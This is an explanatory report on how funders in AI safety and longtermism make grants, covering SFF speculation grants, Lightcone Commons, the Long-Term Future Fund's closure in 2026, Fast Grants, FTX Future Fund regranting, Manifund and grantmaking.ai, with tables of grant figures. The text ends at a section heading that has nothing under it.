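Speculation grants were optional at first. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, applicants who submitted their forms a week before the deadline could request part of their money early, up to $200,000 from each Speculator. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) required every applicant to request a speculation grant and described receiving one as a prerequisite for the round.

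As a result, Speculators now decide which applications the evaluators have to look at, as well as supplying urgent money. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks them, and none specialises in a particular track or theme. The fund told them in 2024 that they didn't need to change much about how they made grants. For the main round of 2026, they had until 6 May, two weeks after applications closed, to select applications for evaluation.

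Speculation grants got smaller when this rule came in. In the four rounds of 2022 and 2023, only six of the 38 speculation grants in the published results were for $20,000 or less. In 2024, 42 of 71 were that small, and many were for exactly $10,000. A grant of that size won't keep an organisation going for long, but it gets the evaluators to consider the application. It also costs a Speculator little if they turn the project down.

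The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure of over 95% is a share of the applications that evaluators assessed, most of which got that far by having a speculation grant. It is therefore not a success rate for all applicants. If 1,000 people had asked for a speculation grant, the figure could be 95% whether Speculators had refused 850 of them or only ten. Applicants who fail at this stage can't learn much from the refusal, because the fund gives no feedback to anyone who wasn't recommended in a round.

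The 2024 results suggest that Speculators can miss projects that evaluators want. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 recommendations, nine of which show no speculation grant. Those applicants presumably got in as exceptions. Eight of the nine received all or most of their recommended money from the Fairness Track, and together they received $1.87 million of the $2.26 million that the Fairness evaluators directed. If the fund had applied its rule strictly, those evaluators couldn't have funded most of what they chose.

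The pattern had disappeared by 2025. Six of that year's 88 recommendations had no speculation grant, and the Fairness evaluators gave those six about $5,000 in total. By then, two of that year's Fairness evaluators, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár, were on the published list of Speculators. Having Speculators who share a track's values may have fixed the problem, though one year's results aren't enough to show that.

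An evaluator can now whitelist an application so that it officially doesn't need a speculation grant, but must then evaluate it. The fund says whitelisting is rare. When a commenter mentioned the option on the launch post for Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka replied that he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that a speculation grant was meaningfully optional.

### Did the evaluators agree with the Speculators?

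The published results show both the early grant and the later recommendation, so they can be used as a rough test of the Speculators' judgement. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants connected with the 2025 round totalled about $7.67 million. About $0.59 million of that, or 8%, exceeded what the evaluators later recommended, spread across seven grantees.

| Grantee, 2025 | Speculation grant | Later recommendation | Excess |
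|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| ALLFED (food supply in disasters) | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
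| James Payor (AI safety research) | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | | | $589,911 |

The sum matches the fund's figure, as does the $7,672,101 total for all 82 speculation grants in the results. But the results list only organisations that received a recommendation, so the fund's matching totals leave out any speculation grant to a project for which the evaluators recommended nothing. If a Speculator gave such a project $40,000, the whole amount was excess.

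There were probably quite a few such grants. If 95% of the roughly 120 proposals in 2025 had speculation grants, 114 did, or 32 more than appear in the results. The median grant in the results was $40,000. If the missing 32 were typical, they would add about $1.3 million and raise the excess from 8% of speculation money to about 21%. If they were all $10,000 entry grants, the excess would be about 11%. These estimates are rough, because both the 120 and the 95% are approximate and the fund may add recommendations to its list later, but 8% is best read as a minimum.

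Small grants also pass this test easily. A Speculator's $10,000 grant passes if the evaluators later recommend at least $10,000 for the project. Of the 15 grants in 2025 that were for $200,000 or more, five exceeded the evaluators' recommendation, including three of the four largest, compared with only two of the 67 smaller grants.

A speculation grant isn't necessarily a bad one because it exceeds the later recommendation. The evaluators recommended some money for all seven projects in the table, and their amount for James Payor almost exactly matched the speculation grant. The two judgements also aren't fully independent. The Millennium Project had a speculation grant of $15,950 and then a recommendation for the same amount, and two other grantees in 2025 also had recommendations equal to their early grants. Someone seems to have looked at how much these applicants had already received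 before settling the final amount.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published comparable figures for the first half of 2022. Figures for later rounds appear in its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) and its announcement for the second half of that year (2023). The figures below exclude grants to projects missing from the published results.

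| Round | Speculation grants | Amount above recommendation | Share | Grants above recommendation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022, first half | $0.74 million | $0.14 million | 18% | 5 of 9 |
| 2022, second half | $0.67 million | under $0.01 million | 1% | 1 of 6 |
| 2023, first half | $2.17 million | $0.20 million | 9% | 1 of 11 |
| 2023, second half | $3.70 million | $1.73 million | 47% | 7 of 12 |
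| 2024 | $4.84 million | $0.85 million | 18% | 7 of 71 |
| 2025 | $7.67 million | $0.59 million | 8% | 7 of 82 |

The 47% for late 2023 exaggerates the disagreement, even though it leaves out $1 million that Tallinn gave to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative, which the fund counts in its published excess. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had a speculation grant of $577,000, and the round recommended only $60,000 for it from Tallinn. But the same round recommended $769,000 for it from another funder, the Future of Life Institute, so the evaluators clearly didn't think funding the centre was a poor use of money. This case makes up about 30% of the excess. Lightspeed Grants had also fixed its amounts before the round did, which left some applicants needing less.

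More than half of the excess in 2024 came from one grant. Speculators gave $480,000 to a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory, but the evaluators recommended $32,000. The results don't include the names of the Speculators behind a grant or the evaluators' reasons, so an outsider can't tell who had the better argument.

The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is the clearest case of Speculators giving far more than the evaluators recommended. In 2024 it received $260,000 in speculation money, and the evaluators recommended $53,000. In 2025 it received another $235,000, and a panel with mostly different members recommended $85,000. At least one Speculator backed it again after the first panel's recommendation. That person may have seen something the evaluators missed. Speculators are free to ignore the round so that they can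 act on such judgments, but the settlement formula includes no way to check whether they were right.

The table shows that Speculators and evaluators usually agree that a project deserves some money, at least among the projects in the results. It gives much less evidence about whether the early money was necessary or whether either group was right.

### Direct grantors at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons has a simpler version. Any funder on the platform can give a budget to a "direct grantor", who can make grants immediately without anyone else's agreement. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget.

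Under these rules, Alice's grant can by default reduce her budget but not increase it. If the round allocated at least $50,000 to the Beta Institute, she would get the full $50,000 back, and her budget would return to $200,000 rather than rise to $249,000. If the round allocated $20,000, she would have $170,000, and if it allocated nothing, she would have $150,000.

A grantor who wants to keep her budget therefore has to pick projects that will clear the round's bar, and she gains nothing automatically from finding an exceptional one. Habryka encourages funders to raise the budgets of grantors whose projects the evaluators rate very highly, and to refund part of a grant that almost cleared the bar. A funder could also wait a year to see what the project produced before deciding, which the older fund's formula doesn't allow.

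Repayment also spreads the cost among funders. Suppose one funder's grantor gives $10,000 to a project, and in the next round that funder and another of equal size both want the project to have at least that much. They split the $10,000, which goes back into the grantor's budget, so the second funder pays for half of a grant that the first one risked alone. If the funders turn the project down, the first funder bears the whole cost. This gives other donors a reason to let someone else go first, but going first also costs less when other funders want to support the same project.

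Funders decide how closely a direct grant is checked. When they pay through the platform's own nonprofit or company, they can review each grant themselves, have staff go through a simple checklist, or have the money sent as soon as possible.

Habryka planned to limit direct grants in the first round. In later rounds, he wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one to two weeks of applying. At launch, it was still unclear how much of their budgets the older fund's Speculators could spend on Lightcone Commons applicants, though Habryka expected them to be allowed to spend some.

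## The Long-Term Future Fund and why it closed in 2026

The researcher who needs $50,000 would have found it simpler to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. It gave money directly to individuals, so she wouldn't have needed a fiscal sponsor, and it accepted applications all year. Its average grant between March 2022 and March 2023 was about $34,600, so her request would have been fairly ordinary.

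### How an application became a grant

The fund originally ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, pushed it to accept applications at any time. She wrote *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) as she stepped down. In it, she guesses that this change greatly increased the fund's impact, because it brought in projects that funders with deadlines or a narrower focus couldn't reach.

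A small group of managers chose the grants, generally working three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. This was partly deliberate. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund in its last years, writes in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded, such as research or running organisations. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work to form deep views of their own.

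One manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 2.9, the researcher would have been funded with scores of 5, 2 and 2, which average 3, but not with scores of 5, 1 and 1, which average about 2.3. Unlike in the S-process, any manager who doubted an application could reduce its chances by giving it a low score.

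The managers offset this by leaning towards a grant when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites about AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it. Two other managers examined it in detail and weren't convinced that it met the bar, and some worried that the websites would give newcomers a poor first impression of the field. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

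Most applications got less discussion than that. By 2023, one manager usually assessed each application and the chair then reviewed it. The fund's host charity carried out due diligence and a legal review before paying approved grants. The host was Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for effective altruism projects, until EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025.

### How the bar moved when money ran short

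In August 2023, Parikh and Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, published an account of what the Long-Term Future Fund would fund at different budgets. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. Zhang then wrote fictional grants based on applications at each level.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A grant the fund might add at this level |
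|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Higher than at $1 million | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science graduate to look for new ways AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months' stipend for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | A Spanish translation of a blog series about the importance of this century ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's funding for a computer science graduate whose earlier grant had produced little, to try a different kind of research ($85,000) |
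| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Conference travel for a student whose paper the managers didn't consider especially impactful ($2,000) |

The fund wanted about $5 million for the next six months but had only about $1 million in reserves and firm promises. It had raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and to 2.9 by August 2023. It was also receiving more and better applications, so more good projects were competing for less money.

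Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university, with an above-average but unexceptional record, who wants a stipend for a project that a well-known mentor likes and the managers don't. The median application of this kind would have just cleared the bar in October 2022 but fallen slightly short three months later.

The fund's policy on saving made these swings larger. It spread donations over months but generally not over years, so a windfall would lower its bar for grants and a shortage would raise it. Zhang and Parikh argued that donors disliked funds that held on to money, and that donors could invest unspent money better than a charity could. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, tried to choose the best grants over decades.

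Coefficient had supplied about 40% of the fund's money. The two organisations decided to separate in 2023, and Coefficient temporarily gave $2 for every $1 from other donors instead of making grants to the fund directly. EA Funds expected the separation to leave large funding gaps and force it to reject applications it considered promising.

The bar peaked around September 2023. Donors then claimed all of the matching money, and by spring 2024 the bar had returned to roughly its early 2023 level. The fund had published a list of fictional grants it would narrowly reject, and Zhang now told donors to read it as a list of grants the fund would narrowly accept.

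The scores were precise only near the threshold, because managers were mainly trying to judge whether an application would clear it. This makes the ranking less reliable for the $100,000 and $10 million budgets. The acceptance rate fell from 30% in the year to March 2023 to 19% in the eleven months from May 2023. The fund became stricter, but its scoring procedure stayed the same.

### From 263 grants in a year to 20

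In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. According to Manifund, the fund usually made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025.

Bergal thought the part-time arrangement had handled the growth badly. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for a reply, but a few waited so long that the mean across the fund's history was 54 days. Managers could plan for a few busy weeks when the fund had fixed rounds, but the open form gave them many deadlines throughout the year. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 brought in more applicants and made each decision harder.

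Hiring more managers brought problems too. Bergal had to spend more time on applications assessed by newcomers, so she held up decisions herself. She described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She listed possible remedies, including a full-time chair, a return to rounds, and turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors.

One former manager replied that busy managers had leaned heavily on their personal networks. The fund easily found people already in the effective altruism movement but was much less likely to notice promising outsiders. New organisations with large budgets took so long to assess that managers tended to fund individuals instead, or to rely on Coefficient's opinion. If that is right, the shortage of time affected which projects got money as well as how long they waited.

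The fund's records show different totals for its grants. As of 1 November 2026, the public database listed 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' payout chart showed 823 grants worth $35.5 million. Private grants probably explain much of the difference. The fund stopped requiring public reports while Bergal was chair, and 11% of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that it didn't report publicly.

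The sources also differ for 2026. The database has 13 grants worth $0.69 million, and the chart has 18 worth $1.52 million. But both show 20 grants worth $1,156,340 for 2025, so missing database entries don't explain that year's collapse.

The merger explains only part of the fall of 80% or more. The host charities stopped processing new grants for just two months, from 1 June to 31 July 2025, as the Centre for Effective Altruism announced that spring in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. A lack of money probably doesn't explain the rest, since the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, more than three times what it gave in 2025. Unless most of that money arrived in 2026, the fund was short of people or of grants it could readily make.

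### Parikh's reasons for closing

In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written in late 2024, one of the fund's managers said people had discussed closing it as early as January 2022. The manager wanted to keep it open because no other funder did all of its jobs, such as supporting independent safety researchers, helping people change careers and backing odd projects. Proposed replacements had often failed quickly or turned out to be narrower than planned. The manager also said that doing these jobs arguably required at least $1 million a year. The fund gave roughly that much in 2025.

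When Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026, he pointed out that few others had been making AI safety grants in 2017. By 2026, several funders were making large numbers of grants for technical research, policy work and career changes. His case is strongest for career changes. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, launched a career-change grant programme in May 2026, and by November it had made 95 grants worth $5.65 million, nearly five times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in all of 2025. The programme removes one of the main reasons people needed the fund, though it doesn't replace a funder that would consider almost any project.

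Parikh also thought that he and the other managers had better uses for their time, including helping with Lightcone Commons. He doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions well. The fund had recruited people because they were good at other work, so it was always likely to lose them to that work. Bergal had run into the same difficulty in 2023, when she wasn't convinced that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking.

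His third reason was legal friction. Most of the fund's grants caused the Centre for Effective Altruism no trouble, but many of those that excited Parikh most did, including grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy or nonpartisan advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the charity. Over time, Parikh found that he was adjusting which grants he would consider to fit what the charity could handle.

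The merger was meant to make EA Funds more robust, so this was an awkward result. The Centre for Effective Altruism had argued that EA Funds, with two full-time employees and complicated grants in many countries, had the best chance of surviving inside a larger organisation. Parikh considered the charity's caution reasonable but said he preferred a different trade-off. He also said the next fund wouldn't inherit this problem. But it has the same host and can make the same kinds of grants, so it will face much of the same friction unless the charity's new procedures reduce it.

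Parikh decided that he and his colleagues would not hand the fund's name to a new team. The fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and he wanted donors to judge their successors on their own grants.

### Where the last $3.7 million went

The managers kept control of about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. They planned to spend most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They gave the rest, about $0.9 million, to the new Transformative AI Fund.

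Lightcone Commons gave the managers a larger set of projects to choose from, including most of the fund's own applications. Parikh said the plan meant they wouldn't have to lower their bar much just to spend the remaining money. The plan also kept the money with people the donors had trusted, since he and Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, would both take part in the round.

Because Habryka also runs Lightcone Commons, the platform waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The fee would have been about $100,000 on the fund's expected contribution of about $2 million. One reader welcomed the waiver but was more concerned that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing the grants, which could bias their choices. The reader thought such conflicts were inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised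 them.

The objection is sound, and it matters more because Habryka and Parikh were also evaluators for the round, so the fund's managers could decide to follow their own recommendations. Parikh's defence is that donors had chosen to rely on these people's judgement. That is a good reason to let them allocate the money, but donors would still need to know about their ties to each recipient.

### What replaced it

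Some of the managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which they had launched in December 2023. It covers technical research, policy and training for new researchers. In its launch statement (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, 2023), the fund promised to screen out projects that might speed up AI development or make dangerous AI look safe. It has published very little about its grants. The fund promises announcements on its home page, *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, which for now shows grants that its team made for the Long-Term Future Fund.

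The AI Risk Mitigation Fund finds projects itself and has no date for opening applications, so the researcher couldn't apply to it directly.

She could apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which is always open and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, rarely more than $300,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). It doesn't fund work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons unless AI is involved. This restriction is a smaller change than it seems, because the Long-Term Future Fund had already narrowed. When FJehn (2025) asked about other global risks in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, Parikh replied that grants outside AI and biosecurity were rare and that even biosecurity grants had become uncommon.

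The larger change is that the new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds modelled this on its Animal Welfare Fund, whose success it credits mainly to a full-time head who hired a strong team. Bergal's main worry was unreliable replies, which a full-time head should reduce. The change also ends the old fund's reliance on grantmakers who spend most of their time on other work in the field, although Parikh's role as a part-time adviser preserves some of it.

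There isn't yet enough evidence to judge the trade-off. At launch, EA Funds declined to promise a response time. By 1 November the fund was quoting six to eight weeks and warning applicants to expect longer, and none of its grants had appeared in the public database. It planned to publish its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

Giving What We Can, which helps donors choose charities, had relied on the old fund for its recommendations after evaluating it in 2023. In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can says its 2023 conclusion doesn't carry over to the new team. But it counts the $0.9 million as a positive sign, because the old managers could have granted that money themselves. It expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are grants to review.

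## How regranting gives individual experts their own budgets

In 2023, Asya Bergal suggested turning the Long-Term Future Fund into a group of independent regrantors. Manifund started its own regranting programme the same year. Manifund says it modelled the programme on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, Fast Grants, and the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme.

### Fast Grants in 2020

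Fast Grants used a panel to choose grants, so it was not a regranting programme, but it showed how quickly a panel could work. Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison started it in April 2020, after they found that leading virologists were waiting for permission to spend their existing grants on COVID-19. a16z's *what we learned doing fast grants* (2021), the organisers' account on a venture capital firm's website, says they launched about ten days after having the idea. They wanted scientists to be able to apply in under 30 minutes, get a decision within 48 hours and receive the money a few days later. The first round met the 48-hour target, but later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to check earlier results.

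The organisers expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in the first week. They eventually received more than 6,000 and made over 260 grants, so about 4% of applicants succeeded. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing, which averages four to eight minutes per application. Each application that won a grant had at least three reviewers, but only one or two of them had to be enthusiastic about it. The organisers doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions.

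The eligibility rule saved a lot of that time. Only scientists who ran their own lab or research programme and were already working on COVID-19 could apply, so universities had already vetted the applicants. The researcher who needs $50,000 has no employer that has vetted her in this way.

In a survey of recipients, 64% told the organisers that their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. Recipients have some reason to overstate a grant's effect to its funder, and the organisers thought most might have found the money elsewhere eventually. Their best guess was that some important work happened perhaps six months sooner. That is plausible, since they reported that the US National Institutes of Health takes 200 to 600 days to make a decision.

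The organisers had expected to help scientists outside the most prestigious universities, but a large share of the money went to the top twenty universities, where many applicants had little or no other funding. The organisers also funded several drug trials in the US, but very few took place because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them.

### The FTX Future Fund's regrantors in 2022

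The Future Fund gave individuals their own budgets and let them choose projects to fund. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022) announced the experiment in February. The fund had invited 21 part-time regrantors, who had about six months to spend their budgets. Regrantors had to find the projects, talk to the grantees and vouch for the work themselves. The fund wanted ideas it would otherwise have missed, so it was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already supported.

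By April 2022, the Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and had set aside over $100 million for the trial. Staff usually approved a regrant within 72 hours, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). Staff checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and otherwise presumed that the regrantor was right.

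One regrantor read a law student's paper on the treaty that bans biological weapons and offered to pay the student, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity full time. Leach's job offer from a law firm was about to expire. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and Leach took the biosecurity work.

At the same time, the fund also tried an open call, which anyone could answer within three weeks, and grants made by its own staff.

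| Route, to mid-2022 | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants under $50,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | 6 |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 3 |

Regrantors made nearly all of the small grants, but about three-quarters of their money went to eleven grants of $500,000 or more. One gave the nonprofit Ought $5 million to build a research assistant based on a language model. Another was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company that Austin Chen co-founded before he started Manifund.

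Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about the other two routes. The open call had drawn over 1,700 applications, taken about twice as long as they hoped, and brought in few founders from outside the movement. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to prepare a proposal, so the open call may have done badly partly because of its deadline.

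Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar, not counting the hours worked by the regrantors, whom the fund also paid. Their pay depended on the volume and quality of their grants, and part of it depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. A regrantor therefore gained by predicting what the central funder would like, as a Speculator does at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

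The fund judged the quality of the grants favourably. Staff had not known about most of the opportunities, and they thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The remaining 20%, about $6 million, depended on trusting the regrantor's judgement. But most of the grants were only a few months old, and the report marked several of its findings as too early to tell.

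More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while some of the most active had spent their entire budgets and received more money. In a similar programme, much of the money given to regrantors would probably go unused.

The fund had also given more than 50 people without budgets a fast way to recommend grants, and it chose partly at random who got a budget and who could only recommend. A reader suggested using random features like this to learn what makes a good grantmaker, by checking a few years later how the grants had turned out. The fund planned to carry out a systematic review once the trial ended in October. FTX collapsed in November and the programme ended with it, so the mid-2022 report remains the fullest account of how it worked.

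### One Manifund grant from proposal to payment

The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private. Readers of its report mostly agreed, arguing that a public list would bring regrantors a flood of requests and let applicants tailor a project to whichever person was easiest to persuade. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name along with the recipient, the project, the amount and the regrantor's reasons, and advises people to use another funder for grants that have to stay private.

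Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000, the largest sum of the 2025 cycle. Neel Nanda, a regrantor who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, asked Forethought to apply. It posted a proposal on Manifund's site, and Nanda gave $200,000 in February 2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public index of every regrant, shows that four others gave that month: Ethan Perez of Anthropic ($100,000), Alexandra Bates ($50,000), Lauren Mangla ($10,000) and Ryan Kidd ($5,000).

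Each could write as much or as little as they liked. Nanda wrote that he thought Forethought's work would do good mainly through high-level strategic thinking. Perez wrote that Forethought had been among the biggest influences on his safety research. Bates added that the group seemed somewhat short of money.

A regrantor's decision is formally a recommendation. Before paying, Manifund checks that the grant is eligible. It doesn't generally allow donations to political campaigns or lobbying, and grants to for-profit companies may need extra checks. It reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason, but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. Regrantors can sometimes fund projects they advise, under a stricter review, but generally can't pay their own salaries. Once Manifund approves a grant, the recipient signs a grant agreement and Manifund transfers the money. Manifund says that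 in urgent cases the recipient can have the money less than a week after the recommendation.

The researcher who needs $50,000 could apply in the same way if she didn't mind strangers reading her plan and budget, but that much would be hard to get. Half of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were for about $5,000 or less, and only ten were for $50,000 or more. A regrantor with $100,000 for the year would have to spend half of it on her. She might do better to ask one regrantor for $10,000 or $20,000 and hope that others contributed too.

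Regrantors often fund the same projects. Of the eight projects that received the most money in the 2025 cycle, seven had money from more than one regrantor. Manifund gives the example of Timaeus, which was a new AI safety research group in 2023. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave first, and Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money from their own budgets because of his grant and endorsement.

Support from several regrantors is therefore weaker evidence for a grant than it seems. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* says of the same grant that the review's writer was not well placed to judge whether the research would succeed, and that it made sense to give weight to endorsements from respected researchers. That is sensible for a technical proposal, but if three more regrantors give because they trust the first, only one expert has actually evaluated the project. The public comments make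 this more likely, because everyone can read the first regrantor's opinion before forming their own.

They also make conflicts of interest public. When Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she wrote that her employer was working with it on new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results contain nothing comparable.

### Who gets a budget, and who gets more

Manifund looks for "taste", "dealflow" and "hustle" in the people who manage its regranting budgets. Taste means good judgement about people and projects, ideally shown by having backed something early that later did well. Dealflow, an investor's term, means the supply of opportunities that reaches someone through their work and contacts. A manager who meets many young researchers has more of it than one who works alone. Hustle means looking for projects to fund instead of waiting for applications. Manifund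 asks managers to have at least one of the three, preferably more, and to commit about five hours a month.

Manifund also tries to choose regrantors from different places, subjects and employers, since a second regrantor who knows the same London researchers as the first adds little. In 2025 it mostly avoided inviting people who already made grants for a living, since they had other money to direct. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, because Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000. But for 2026 it said it would be excited to invite grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and another funder, Macroscopic, who often see projects that are too small or too odd for their employers.

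Some of Manifund's regrantors started as grantees. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, received Manifund money before he had his own budget, and a 2026 list of people Manifund would like to recruit includes the founders of Timaeus and of two other organisations it funded early. They know what a new project needs, and they also know one another. The same list includes Weinberg, whom Manifund identifies as Chen's wife.

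Manifund can top up the budget of a regrantor whose grants look exciting, and donors can add money to the budget of anyone they trust. Manifund has no equivalent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's settlement formula, so regrantors don't have to please a later panel, but they do have to impress Manifund or a donor to get more money. This leaves time to see how grants turn out, as people have been able to do with the first grants made by Joel Becker, who has been a regrantor every year.

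The index of the 2025 cycle shows that budgets had become very unequal. Nanda gave about $450,000 and Becker about $350,000, together 40% of the money. Kidd made the most grants, 38, averaging less than $6,000 each. Three of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for 2025, including O'Gara, don't appear in the index.

### How much the programme has given

Since 2023, Manifund's regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for $2.0 million of this. Manifund counts 13 regrantors in that cycle, though the index lists 14 people, two of whom gave $100 each. Regrantors made the other 185 grants, worth about $3.1 million, in 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 cycle was not a sharp expansion. Its $2.0 million is about 0.5% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone.

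Manifund gave donors two funding targets for 2026. With $2 million, it could run a similar programme, giving 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start. With $5 million, it would start 15 people who had proved themselves with $200,000 each and 20 more with $50,000 each. Those budgets total $4 million, leaving up to $1 million for top-ups. Its later list of 34 possible regrantors suggests a different use for the $2 million, with $50,000 for each of them, though not everyone on the list had agreed to take part.

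Employees of AI companies have been among Manifund's best regrantors, and it now plans to ask them to fund part of their own budgets. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can also join as a fully self-funded regrantor.

Such a person would find it harder to donate directly, because many of the recipients aren't charities. Most donor-advised funds pay only established charities, so a donor using one to support the researcher would have to wait while she found a fiscal sponsor. Manifund handles the sponsorship, the agreement and the transfer, and it can also handle loans and investments. Jueyan Zhang, who runs a fund called AISTOF, has used it to lend $400,000 to the research group Ink & Switch. When a borrower repays, Manifund generally returns the money to the regrantor's account for use on something else.

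The trial run was a microgrant programme by Leo Gao, who wanted ambitious, unusual ideas and said he was tired of how academics write proposals. He asked Chen for help with the logistics and launched the same day. Manifund reported that by mid-2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety work.

Gao's scheme is as quick as any in this field, but someone who pays for the whole budget isn't regranting in the original sense. A donor who gives a regrantor $100,000 is relying on that person's judgement and can decline to give again. A self-funded regrantor has no such donor and can keep making grants after a run of poor ones until the money runs out, though Manifund still reviews the grants and they remain on the public record.

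### grantmaking.ai's public round

Three of Manifund's regrantors, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, also reviewed applications for a new platform, grantmaking.ai. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) described a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with ratings and comments to help donors choose among them. To fill the database, the team ran a $1 million round. Anton Makiievskyi funded it, and Manifund handled the payments.

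The terms would have suited the researcher, since grants ran from $5,000 to $50,000 and individuals could apply without a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) opened applications on 29 June, promised a priority review to anyone who applied by 13 July, and gave 28 July as the target for finishing. She would have had to let the public read most of her application, report any money she raised elsewhere during the round, and publish a short quarterly update if she won a grant.

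Small grants don't help everyone. One reader, who volunteered in AI safety while working full-time, wrote that $5,000 would change nothing for him. He would leave his job only if he knew he could raise enough to live on, and he wanted pledges that took effect once they reached that total. Brooks told him to ask for the smallest amount that would let him quit, say $30,000 for six months, so that he would get all of it or nothing. That works when one funder will pay the whole sum, but it doesn't solve donor-chicken.

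Anyone could comment on the applications, and the team set aside $100,000 of the $1 million as regranting budgets for the best commenters. People the team had never met could become regrantors by writing good assessments in public, whereas Manifund mostly picks people whose work it already knows. The chance of a budget also gave commenters a reason to write what the people awarding the budgets wanted to read.

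Another reader worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or defer to well-known names. He suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately, then recording how it changed after they read the discussion, which would show whether public debate improved decisions or only produced herding. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

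## The case for many fast, independent grantmakers

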